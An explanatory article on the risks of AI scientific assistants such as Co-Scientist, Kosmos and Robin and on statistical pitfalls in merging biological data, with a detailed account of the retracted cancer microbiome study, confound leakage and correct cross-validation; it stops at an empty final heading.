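# Risks of AI-driven hypothesis generation and data integration in biological research

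## How AI systems turn biological data into hypotheses

Biologists increasingly use AI systems to help decide what to test next. These systems take in some mixture of gene and protein measurements, patient records and published papers, and produce hypotheses. A hypothesis is a claim that an experiment could show to be wrong, such as "blocking this protein will kill these cancer cells". A system that proposes hypotheses, analyses data or searches the literature for researchers is usually called a scientific assistant. Most of the problems arise because producing a hypothesis this way costs much less than testing it.

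One hypothesis that was tested in the laboratory came from Co-Scientist, a system that Google built on its language model Gemini. Researchers asked it for a ranked list of drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and excluded any drug with existing laboratory evidence against the disease. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that experts picked three candidates from the list. One was KIRA6, which blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. Co-Scientist's own novelty review rated the idea moderately new, noting that others had already explored IRE1α in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6.

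The team then tested KIRA6 on cells. In one leukaemia cell line, the drug produced half of its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in a non-cancerous line. This difference was promising, but two of the other three leukaemia lines needed more KIRA6 than the non-cancerous cells did, and the other two drugs had little effect on the leukaemia cells. KIRA6 therefore had a real but rather narrow effect. People wrote the request, chose from the list and ran the assays.

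### Three kinds of system

The most traditional approach is a statistical model trained on merged omics and clinical data. Omics data are measurements of thousands of molecules at once, such as every protein that a machine can detect in a blood sample. Data integration means combining datasets of different kinds or origins so that one analysis can use them all. Each patient becomes a row in a table and each protein a column. In the simplest version the model gives every protein a weight and adds up the results:

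score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here x₁ is the amount of the first protein, w₁ is its weight, and p is the number of proteins. Training sets the weights so that the model's predictions best match known outcomes, such as who survived. Proteins with large weights then become candidates for an experiment. A protein with a large weight helps to predict the outcome but may play no part in causing it.

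Other models learn from very large biological collections and then predict things that nobody has measured. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Some models use a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are drugs, genes and diseases and the lines are recorded relations ("this drug inhibits this protein"). TxGNN looks for missing lines between drugs and diseases, including diseases new to the model. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) objects that TxGNN depends on the quality of its graph and that its developers reported no end-to-end validation of its predictions. The paper promotes a rival method, but its point about the graph applies to any model that uses one.

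An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, and takes many steps towards the goal. Designers often split the work among several agents, so that one proposes ideas and another criticises them. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, this is attractive because it makes disagreement and staged evaluation explicit parts of the computation.

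In practice these kinds of model are combined, because agents use the others as tools. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics*, also a review, sketches how this would work for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. One agent would search the medical literature for genes that modify the disease. Another would fetch public data on gene activity in patients, and the system would compare the pattern with drug databases to find compounds that act on the same pathways. *Omics data discovery agents* describes a system that reprocesses the raw data behind published studies and pools the results in a meta-analysis that allows the true effect to differ between studies. A single sentence of output from such a system may rest on a paper, a dataset, a database and a fitted model, and a mistake in any of them can reach the final text without any visible sign of the error.

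### Co-Scientist: a tournament of ideas

A Co-Scientist run starts when a scientist enters a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The software turns the goal into a plan with constraints and criteria. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. A Supervisor agent then divides the work among six specialised agents, which all run on Gemini but have different instructions.

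The Generation agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and drafts hypotheses. It can also simulate a debate among several experts to produce a refined hypothesis. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without any search to discard obviously flawed ideas, then a fuller review with a literature search. In its deepest review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and checks each one separately. If an assumption is false, the agent rejects the hypothesis only if the central idea depends on that assumption.

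Hypotheses then compete. The Ranking agent compares them two at a time and picks a winner, and every result moves an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use. Each hypothesis enters at 1200. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated A should beat one rated B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time, and an upset win earns more points than an expected one. The top-ranked hypotheses meet in debates of several turns, and the rest get a single quick comparison. A Proximity agent groups similar ideas, which makes it more likely that close rivals face each other.

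The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses from the top-ranked ones by merging two, simplifying one, filling a gap from the literature or deliberately taking a different direction. Each new version has to win its own matches and never overwrites the original, which gives a good idea some protection against a bad revision. Finally, the Meta-review agent summarizes the faults that recur in reviews and debates, and the software adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round. All the "learning" is in those instructions, and Gemini itself does not change. The Meta-review agent also writes the overview that the scientist reads.

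Across 203 research goals, ratings rose on average the longer the system ran. But the same model wrote the entries and judged the matches, and Gottweis and colleagues warn in the preprint that the rating may favour qualities that have little to do with accuracy. When they checked the ratings on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is somewhat reassuring, but open research questions have no known answers to check the ratings against.

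Expert rankings provide only weak evidence that Co-Scientist outperforms other AI systems. Experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an expected average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, and Gottweis and colleagues agree that evaluations of this size cannot support reliable conclusions.

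### Kosmos and Robin: bringing in the data

Co-Scientist works mainly from the literature. Kosmos, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) built at the company Edison Scientific, also analyses a dataset that the scientist supplies along with a broad objective. In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks in parallel. Some go to a data analysis agent, which writes and runs code in a notebook (a file that keeps code and results together), and others go to an agent that searches and reads papers. Summaries of the results go into a shared, structured record, which Kosmos queries to choose the tasks for the next cycle. The developers call this record a "world model", a phrase that elsewhere in AI usually means an internal simulation of how an environment behaves.

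Agents tend to lose coherence after many actions. The shared record addresses this problem, allowing Kosmos to run for up to 12 hours. In an average run, Kosmos executes about 42,000 lines of code across 166 data analysis sessions and reads about 1,500 papers across 36 literature sessions. It then writes three or four reports, citing a notebook or a paper for every statement.

A claim with citations can be traced to its sources but still be wrong. Outside scientists judged about four fifths of a sample of statements from Kosmos reports accurate. Checking the claims is also slow. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a Kosmos run equals roughly four months of human work, assuming that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one notebook's worth of analysis. At that rate, the reading alone takes 375 hours, so in practice a lab will check only part of a report.

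*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of the same name from the research organisation FutureHouse. The system uses two literature agents, Crow and Falcon, to choose a laboratory test for a disease and to assess drugs to try in that test. People run the experiment, a third agent, Finch, analyses the data, and Robin uses the results to propose the next round of drugs.

### Six basic terms

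Suppose a laboratory measures 5,000 proteins in the blood of 60 people, 30 with a liver disease and 30 without, and trains a model to tell the two groups apart. The model classifies all 60 people correctly, but this result could still be worthless for several reasons.

*Overfitting* means fitting chance patterns in one dataset, so that performance drops on new data. With 5,000 proteins and only 60 people, some weighted sum of proteins will almost certainly separate the groups perfectly, even if none of the proteins is related to the liver. The model may then do no better than chance on another 60 people.

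A *confounder* is a factor tied to both the measurements and the outcome that creates a misleading association between them. If the patients are on average 20 years older than the healthy volunteers, the model can tell the two groups apart using proteins that change with age. Recruiting more people in the same way would not help, since the new patients would be older too.

A *batch effect* is a difference between measurements caused by where, when or how someone processed the samples. Suppose the laboratory tested the patients' blood in March and the volunteers' blood in June, after a change of chemicals. Some protein measurements will differ between the groups because of the chemicals, and the model cannot distinguish these differences from those caused by disease.

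*Data leakage* occurs when a model in development receives information it would not have in real use, which inflates its test score. A common and easy mistake is to pick the 20 proteins that best separate all 60 people before setting 15 of them aside as a test group. Those 15 have already influenced the choice of proteins, so they no longer provide an independent test.

A *baseline* is a simple prediction that a complex model must beat to show that it adds something. If age alone identifies 80% of new cases correctly and the protein model identifies 81%, then the 5,000 protein measurements have improved the result by one percentage point.

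A *null model* is a simulation of the results that chance alone would give. The researchers can shuffle the labels "ill" and "healthy" among the 60 people at random, rerun the whole analysis, and repeat this a thousand times. In a typical shuffled run, about 250 of the 5,000 proteins will look different between the groups at the usual threshold of 5%. If the real labels give 260 such proteins, that is barely more than chance would produce.

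### A good score, a passed test and a known mechanism

These terms mostly concern whether a prediction *scores well*, meaning that it agrees with existing data. BioDiscoveryAgent, a language-model agent that chooses which genes to perturb in the next experiment, was benchmarked this way. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the benchmark compares the agent's choices with existing datasets and involves no new experiments.

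A hypothesis *survives a test* when researchers fix its prediction in advance, then collect new experimental data that could have contradicted the prediction but did not (a prospective test). KIRA6 passed one in a single leukaemia cell line, but the claim tested was only about cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues call these experiments a viability check and list many things that could still go wrong in a patient, including poor absorption of the drug and effects on unintended targets.

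A positive test result is also weaker evidence when hypotheses are easy to generate. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of false ones. If 10 of 100 hypotheses are true, the experiment passes on average 8 true ones and 4.5 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true, is 64%. If an AI system expands the list to 1,000 hypotheses without adding any true ones, the experiment passes 8 true ones and about 50 false ones, and the value falls to 14%. A scientific assistant's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well it ranks hypotheses, because lengthening the list alone makes positive results less reliable. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check candidates with almost no effort and generating huge numbers of them is worthwhile,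 with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

A *mechanism is understood* when researchers know the steps by which a cause produces its effect well enough to predict what will happen if they break one of them. Kosmos stopped short of this when its developers gave it chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice, taken in an experiment on why cooling protects the brain from injury. In the cooled mice, levels of the raw materials of nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) had fallen, and levels of several finished nucleotides had risen. Kosmos interpreted this as a sign that the cells were recycling old nucleotides.

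The scientists who ran the original experiment had reached the same interpretation, and for the 15 top chemicals the two sets of estimates were nearly identical (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). This match shows that Kosmos did the calculation properly, but it is weaker evidence about brains than it may seem, because both analyses used the same mice. Kosmos also ruled out the alternative, that the cells were making nucleotides from scratch, but the data could not settle that. The measurements covered how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast cells were making it or using it up, so a high level could mean either faster production or slower use. Mitchener and colleagues concede that Kosmos's conclusion on this point is not definitive.

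Robin's study of eye cells has a similar limit. A drug that made the cells engulf more debris also tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, which could be part of how the drug works. But Ghareeb and colleagues leave open whether the changes in gene activity are specific to the drug or would follow from anything that makes the cells engulf more.

### Systems in use in late 2026

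Researchers outside the developers' own laboratories have begun using AI scientific assistants. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced in May that individual researchers would be able to use it through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. The drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories have been trying out a version for organisations.

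In June, Anthropic released a competitor called Claude Science, described in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). Its coordinating agent draws on more than 60 scientific databases and can call specialised biological models such as Evo 2 and Boltz-2. Each output comes with a history of the code and messages behind it. This is a form of provenance record, a log of the data, code, model versions, prompts and human decisions that led to a result. Manifold Bio, which designs drugs to home in on particular tissues, used the software to choose targets for its latest experiments. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses it to study inherited risk of brain tumours and reports that analyses take about a tenth of the time they used to. These accounts come from a product announcement, so they were presumably selected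 from satisfied users, although Francis's group did validate the results independently.

Academic groups have built their own systems. *OpenScientist* describes an open-source agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude and by default goes through ten rounds of analysis and reading. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in November. According to Frontier's index entry on it, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), the agent used blood proteins to build a statistical model that predicted survival in a group of people whose data the evaluators had kept hidden. The robot scientist Eve, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, now also includes language models. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that Eve picks questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results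 with minimal human intervention.

Published evidence on these systems lags behind the software. When *Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026, the version of Co-Scientist described ran on Gemini 2.0, and that of Robin on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Those models were already about a year old or more. Co-Scientist's design does not depend on a particular model, and its developers expect newer ones to improve the hypotheses considerably. They probably will, but a better model is still limited to the data and papers it can access, and Co-Scientist reads open-access literature, which rarely reports failed experiments.

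## Combining datasets without creating a false signal

Merging data from several hospitals, instruments or reference databases gives a model more to learn from, but it also brings in batch effects. If these are correlated with the disease, the model can learn to detect them instead of the disease.

Suppose a study has 100 cancer patients (cases) and 100 healthy people (controls). Centre A processed 90 of the cases and 10 of the controls, and centre B processed the rest. A model that labels every sample from A a case and every sample from B a control is right for 180 of the 200 samples, or 90%, without using any biological difference between cases and controls. This can happen even if the data has no column for the centre, because a few proteins that centre A's machine measures slightly too high can reveal where a sample was processed. Setting aside some samples for testing would not expose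 the problem, since they come from the same two centres in the same proportions. The failure becomes visible only when the model is tested within a single centre, where it gives every sample the same label, or on samples from a third centre that was not in the training data.

### The cancer microbiome: human DNA counted as bacteria

In 2020 Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Nature* that almost every type of cancer has a distinctive mixture of microbes. Their data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours. The atlas is meant for studying human genes, but sequencing picks up any DNA in a sample, so the data could also contain traces of bacteria and viruses. The team counted microbial sequences in 17,625 samples and trained models to tell each cancer type from all the others. Most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate. Some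 worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer, and the work led to a start-up called Micronoma.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, re-analysed the data and found two errors, either of which was enough to invalidate the result.

The first error was counting human sequences as bacterial. A sequencing machine produces millions of short stretches of sequence, called reads. Poore's team took the reads that had not matched the human genome and compared them with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes, using a program that looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters. Many of these reads were still human, because matching is imperfect. Gihawi and colleagues checked three cancer types and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads left in each sample. Many bacterial genomes in public databases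 are unfinished drafts that contain bits of human DNA by mistake. The team's database did not include the human genome, so the leftover human reads could match only these mislabelled bits, and the program counted them as bacteria.

In one bladder tumour, for example, the original study reported 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus*. When Gihawi and colleagues built a database from the *Streptococcus* genomes that were public in 2016, the program assigned 1.4 million pairs of reads to the bacterium, but 98% of these matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the same database reduced the count to 10,792. With a cleaner database of complete bacterial genomes and the human genome, only one *Streptococcus* read remained.

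The original counts for the other cancers were no more accurate. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, compared counts for 4,550 samples and found that half of the original figures were at least 56 times too high.

### A virus that was not there

Human reads in every sample would not by themselves make a kidney tumour distinguishable from a lung tumour, but the second error could. Because the atlas samples came from many centres, Poore's team normalised the counts to put them on a common scale and remove technical differences, then trained the models on the normalised values.

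One of the microbes in the table was Hepandensovirus, which infects crustaceans. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus, and it had just two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma (a cancer of the adrenal gland) had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples had a value that low or lower. Classifying every sample at or below this value as adrenal cancer would therefore find 90% of the adrenal tumours and wrongly flag about 0.4% of the other samples. In the data that the team had cleaned most strictly, this virus carried the most weight in the model for adrenal cancer.

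Gihawi and colleagues then kept only samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so that nothing in the raw table could distinguish one cancer from another. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original team's code on the result. Across 32 cancer types, the typical model correctly identified 94% of the tumours of its type and rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones. The models' performance must have come entirely from the normalisation.

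Gihawi and colleagues could not say which step of the normalisation had gone wrong. Tonkin-Hill's *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) shows one way normalisation can fail. Supervised normalisation uses the outcome of interest as an input, to protect real differences while removing technical ones. Tonkin-Hill simulated 200 samples in four batches and assigned them two made-up diseases that had no effect on any microbe. Normalisation did no harm when each disease was spread evenly across the batches, but when one disease was more common in some batches, the normalised samples falsely separated by disease.

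In a later update, Tonkin-Hill acknowledged that Poore's team had protected the sample type (tumour, normal tissue or blood) and not the cancer type, which makes this kind of imprint less likely in the real study. But sample type was also correlated with hospital, so Tonkin-Hill did not rule it out.

### The original authors' defence

The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, stood by its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). They point out that the normalisation software never received the cancer types. When they trained separate models on data from each of seven sequencing centres, so that there were no differences between centres to remove, raw counts predicted cancer type about as well as normalised ones. They found human DNA contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and dropping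 all 145 affected groups of microbes made little difference to the models. They also objected that their critics had used a more complete human genome that did not exist in 2020.

The 1% figure is less reassuring than it seems because a single contaminated genome can match tens or hundreds of thousands of human reads. Ge and colleagues explain that this happens because the human DNA in bacterial genomes is mostly repeats, which occur in the human genome in enormous numbers. The models' performance without the affected microbes is better evidence, and it fits Tonkin-Hill's view that misclassified human DNA probably did not account for the separation between the cancers.

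The comparison within centres is the best argument for the original analysis, since it suggests that normalisation did not create the whole signal. But raw counts can also contain a batch effect. Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues had already found that contaminating microbes in the atlas differ between sequencing centres, and each centre received tissue from many hospitals, which tended to supply particular cancers. *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict cancer type without any microbial data. The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random tumour of the right type above a random tumour of another type (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Within a single sequencing centre, the name of the hospital alone gave a median AUC of 0.92. Across the atlas, the technical variables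 that the original team had used for batch correction gave 0.975. A model could therefore appear to recognise cancers very well when it was recognising hospitals by their contaminants.

Tonkin-Hill tried to remove the hospital effect from data on 1,809 tumours of 16 types, along with any microbes that also appeared in normal tissue. A model trained on the remaining data identified the cancer type correctly 6% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would have been right 11% of the time. The original data may still have contained a real signal, because hospital and cancer type are so closely tied that removing the effect of one removes much of the effect of the other. Tonkin-Hill concedes that the correction was strict.

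In another reply, *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, Austin and Korem (2025) argue that a legitimate transformation can turn a column of zeros into something that predicts disease. (Both also co-wrote the original team's 2024 defence.) Their example is the centred log-ratio, which divides each count by the geometric mean of its own sample and takes the logarithm. Two samples might have no reads from some virus, while two other microbes have counts of 99 and 999 in the first sample and 9 and 9 in the second. After 1 is added to every count, because zero has no logarithm, the virus gets a value of −1.67 in the first sample and −0.67 in the second. The difference is real information about the other two microbes rather than the virus.

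So zeros that become predictive are not proof of an error, but this probably does not explain the Hepandensovirus values. A transformation that treats each sample separately would rarely give 71 tumours the same value to nine decimal places. The identical values look more like the result of an adjustment to a whole group of samples.

### The retraction and what survived

*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024. According to the retraction notice, as reported by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the data no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. All the authors agreed to the retraction, four months after publishing their defence. By then other papers had cited the study 610 times.

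More than a dozen groups had downloaded its data and built on them. Some used the inflated raw counts and others used the normalised values, so they inherited different errors. One group published a microbial signature for breast cancer survival, drawn from a model that included Methanothermus, a microbe from deep-sea hydrothermal vents. Another trained models to predict cancer prognosis and drug response. It withdrew its paper after re-analysing its data with updated methods and failing to reproduce the results, according to the retraction note (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025).

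Part of the original idea has survived in cleaner data. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues studied 8,908 patients with 22 cancer types from Genomics England, a British project with much weaker batch effects. Colorectal tumours did have a distinctive community of microbes, and the model was right for 95% of the tumours it classified as colorectal. The same pattern appeared in two other datasets. But for the typical cancer type, only 18% of the model's classifications were correct. This difference is roughly what a biologist would have expected, because bowel tumours grow among bacteria.

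Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, are more optimistic. They compared two newer sets of microbial counts from the atlas, one from the original team and one from its critics. For most of the 24 cancer types, the profile in one set was closer to the same cancer's profile in the other set than to the profiles of other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological. This seems too strong, because both sets come from largely the same samples, and a contaminant that a hospital introduced would show up in both. They list batch effects among the factors they did not account for.

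Its survival results, which are negative, are more persuasive. The two sets of counts produced 85 links between a microbe and patient survival, but only four appeared in both. Shuffling the sample labels at random produced about as many.

No sound evidence supports the claim that nearly every cancer has a microbial signature good enough for diagnosis, but some tumours may still have a weaker one. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review from September 2026, describes the question as unresolved for tissues that contain very little microbial DNA.

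### Ways to combine the data

The best protection is a balanced design, in which each centre processes cases and controls in the same proportion. Differences between centres then add noise but do not favour either group. The design has to be in place before anyone runs the samples, so it cannot help a researcher or AI agent merging public datasets. It also does not correct for differences between the patients themselves. *The microbiome as a systems-level regulator*, a 2026 review, notes that some links between gut microbes and disease disappeared once researchers adjusted for inflammation and for how quickly food passes through the gut.

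If the design is unbalanced, the usual remedy is batch correction, and the simplest kind subtracts each centre's average. In the 90/10 study, suppose a protein really is 10 units higher in cases and the centres themselves do not differ. Centre A's average is 9 units above the normal level, because 90% of its samples are cases, and centre B's is 1 unit above. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between cases and controls from 10 units to 3.6, an over-correction that can hide a real effect.

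Supervised correction avoids this by estimating the disease difference and the centre difference together, then subtracting only the centre difference. But the estimate of the centre difference is always slightly wrong, and in an unbalanced study this error creates a false difference between cases and controls. In the 90/10 study, an ordinary significance test on the corrected data would flag about 24% of irrelevant proteins instead of the 5% the researchers intended. With 5,000 such proteins, that is about 1,200 false leads, compared with the 250 they would expect.

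It is safer to leave the measurements unchanged and include the centre as a variable in the final statistical model. Tonkin-Hill notes that this is the usual advice in gene activity studies, where researchers use corrected values mostly for plots. The test then allows for the uncertainty, and the false positive rate returns to 5%. However, this cannot recover the information lost to the poor design. The 200 samples in the 90/10 study provide only as much information for comparing cases with controls as about 72 samples in a balanced study. If centre A had processed all the cases and centre B all the controls, no software could separate the effect of the disease from that of the centre, and the only solution would be to collect more samples.

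Researchers who want a prediction, and not just a list of proteins, usually estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the samples into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. To avoid data leakage, they should estimate any correction from the training folds only, then apply it to the test fold. This does not fix a confounded study, because centre and disease are correlated in every fold. It also provides no correction for a hospital that was not in the training data.

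Researchers can also leave the datasets unmerged, compare cases with controls within each centre, and then pool the results. In the 90/10 study, this keeps as much information as including the centre in the model, and it makes disagreements between centres easy to see. It doesn't work for any centre that has only cases or only controls.

A similar choice exists for different kinds of omics data. *Ten quick tips for avoiding pitfalls in multi-omics data integration analyses* (Chicco, Cumbo and Angione, 2023) distinguishes early integration, which puts all the measurements into one table, from late integration, which trains one model per data type and combines the predictions. An intermediate approach looks for patterns that the data types share. Early integration tends to produce enormous, noisy tables. Late integration avoids them but can miss relationships between, for example, a gene and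 its protein. It also does not remove batch effects. If one hospital supplied most of the cases, the gene model and the protein model can both learn to recognise that hospital, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### When removing a confounder leaks it

Age, sex and other illnesses can also be confounders, and researchers often adjust for them with confound regression. For each measurement, they fit a straight-line prediction from the confounder and subtract it from the measured value. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that this procedure can add information about the confounder to the data instead of removing it.

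One test used a model that detects attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from recordings of speech. The data covered 126 people and 6,016 speech features. Depression often accompanies ADHD, so a model might pick up signs of depression instead. Without correction, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.71. After researchers corrected for age, sex, education and depression scores, the AUC rose to 0.86. This increase alone doesn't show that the correction removed noise and revealed the true signal.

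To check, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled every voice feature among the participants, breaking any link between the features and the people they came from. They then corrected the shuffled features for depression, and the model reached an AUC of 0.84. The information could only have come from the depression scores. It leaked even though the team had cross-validated carefully, estimating the correction on the training folds alone.

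For example, suppose a yes/no feature, coded 1 and 0, is "yes" for 50% of people without depression and 52% of people with it. Confound regression subtracts each group's average, leaving values of 0.50 or −0.50 for people without depression and 0.48 or −0.52 for people with it. The averages are now equal, as intended, but every value reveals which group a person belongs to. A decision tree can exploit gaps this small, though the linear models that Hamdan and colleagues tried did not benefit. The voice features were continuous and leaked less cleanly, because their distributions were lopsided and the subtraction moved the groups apart.

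The Hepandensovirus values resemble this example, although nobody has shown that the cause was the same. In an early reply, the original team dismissed the adrenal tumours' values because they differed from the rest by only 0.006. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, responded that the algorithms used can build a rule from small differences.

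A score that rises after a confounder is removed is therefore suspicious. Shuffling the features and repeating the correction is a quick test, and a good score on shuffled features is strong evidence of a leak. A poor score is weaker evidence that there is no leak, since the test missed one in one of Hamdan and colleagues' own simulations, and they know of no method that can rule one out. Researchers can instead match cases with controls who have similar depression scores, but this can mean discarding a lot of data.

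### Checks on a merged dataset

A sensible first check is to predict the outcome from the batch information alone, as Gihawi, Wood and colleagues did with hospital names. This takes minutes and gives a baseline.

Researchers can also do the reverse and try to predict the batch from the corrected measurements. If this works, either the correction has left traces of the batch or the batches contain different kinds of patients. If it fails, the correction may have been successful, or it may have removed real biological differences as well. A known biological difference can help distinguish these last two possibilities. Human papillomavirus causes most cervical cancers, and Ge and colleagues found more than 1,000 reads from it in 50 of 64 cervical tumours, but in only one of 66 non-tumour samples from the same group of patients. A correction that erased this difference would be too strong.

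Shuffling labels across a whole dataset can't rule out confounding by centre, because it also breaks the link between disease and centre. A badly confounded model therefore passes the test. Sepich-Poore and colleagues shuffled their sample labels and took the collapse in their models' performance as evidence against bias. In the 90/10 study, the same test would cut the score of a model that uses only the centre from 90% to about 50%, making the 90% look impressive. The right null model shuffles the labels *within* each centre. Centre A then still has 90 cases and 10 controls, and the score stays at 90%, showing that the model has learned only the centre.

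Researchers should also check the raw data for the features a model weights most heavily. For one kind of kidney cancer, the top feature in several of the original models was the bacterium Thiorhodospira. Of the 92 kidney samples, 85 had no reads from it and seven had exactly one, four of them from tumours and three from normal tissue. Those counts give no reason to expect the bacterium to separate tumours from normal tissue, yet its normalised values did so almost perfectly. An AI agent that downloads only the normalised values cannot make this comparison. An agent that reprocesses the original reads can, but it will repeat the counting error if it uses the same contaminated database.

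Finally, researchers should ask whether the top features make biological sense. A grapevine virus was the top feature for cervical cancer, and a bacterium that causes disease in coral was the top feature for a cancer of the eye. These oddities first made the critics suspicious. But a plausible feature can also be an artefact. Few readers would have questioned finding *Streptococcus* in a bladder tumour, because it lives in people and causes infections. The original study reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per bladder cancer sample, and the re-analysis found 36.

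## Testing a model on data that is truly new to it

A model's test score is only informative if the test samples differ from the training data as much as future samples will. In biology, the test samples are often too similar to the training data. In the cancer microbiome study, the test samples came from the same hospitals as the training samples. Test samples can also come from the same patients, contain close relatives of the training proteins, or have already influenced the choice of features.

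### Five thousand random features

With thousands of features and a few dozen samples, some features will match the outcome by luck. The standard example, quoted in a programming note by devmacrile, comes from Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. It has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 features. The features are random numbers unrelated to the classes, so any model will be wrong about half the time on new samples.

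Suppose a researcher uses all 50 samples to pick the 100 features that correlate best with the class labels, and only then starts five-fold cross-validation. The classifier gives each test sample the label of the most similar training sample. In 50 simulations of this procedure, the average estimated error was 3%.

With 50 samples, a random feature typically has a correlation with the labels of about 1/√50, or 0.14, either positive or negative. The best 100 of 5,000 will all have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more. These correlations are due to chance, but they also appear in the ten samples in each test fold, because the researcher used those samples to choose the features. In the textbook's example, the chosen features still had an average correlation of 0.28 with the labels when measured in just ten of the samples. In ten new samples, the average would be about zero. A hundred small correlations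 that all point the right way are enough for nearly perfect predictions.

The correct order is:

1. Divide the samples into folds.
2. Set one fold aside.
3. Choose the features and fit the model using only the other folds.
4. Predict the labels in the fold set aside and record the error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every fold and average the errors.

Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* describes a similar simulation with 200 people and 1,000 random genes. Choosing the best 20 genes before cross-validation gave an error of 3%, while choosing them again within each fold gave an error close to 50%. The folds will usually produce different lists of genes, which is fine because cross-validation estimates the error of the whole procedure. The final list comes from running the procedure once more on all the samples.

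Other choices that depend on the data also belong in step 3. If a researcher tries many model settings and reports the best cross-validated score, that score is too optimistic. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) showed this with data that contained no signal. Its remedy is nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop picks the settings and an outer loop measures the error. The textbook makes an exception for steps that ignore the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 most variable features, but *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) argues that these can also bias the estimate. Doing these steps inside the folds is safer.

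*Cross-validation and the Bootstrap*, a set of course slides, shows how much testing on new data matters in a real study. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues used all 78 patients to choose 70 of 4,918 genes for predicting the outcome of breast cancer. The slides compare this signature with clinical measures in the same patients. It seemed to multiply the odds of the predicted outcome by about 60, with much stronger evidence than for any clinical measure. The slides then repeat the comparison, predicting each patient's outcome from genes chosen without that patient. The signature still had some predictive value, but the factor fell to about 5, and the evidence was no stronger than for a simple clinical measure, whether the tumour had grown into blood vessels.

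The bias can also be small. *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification* reports an AUC of 0.910 when 19 small molecules were selected before cross-validation and 0.901 when selection was done within each fold. Eleven of the 19 were chosen in every fold, so the signal was probably strong enough that chance had little effect.

The correct order removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020) describes tests on 20 real datasets with only ten samples per class. The features with the lowest cross-validation error were not the ones that did best on the large remainder of the data. Ten per class is unrealistically few, as the paper acknowledges, but even on a separate test set of 50 samples, a model that guesses at random between two classes gets 60% or more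 right about one time in ten.

### How common leakage is

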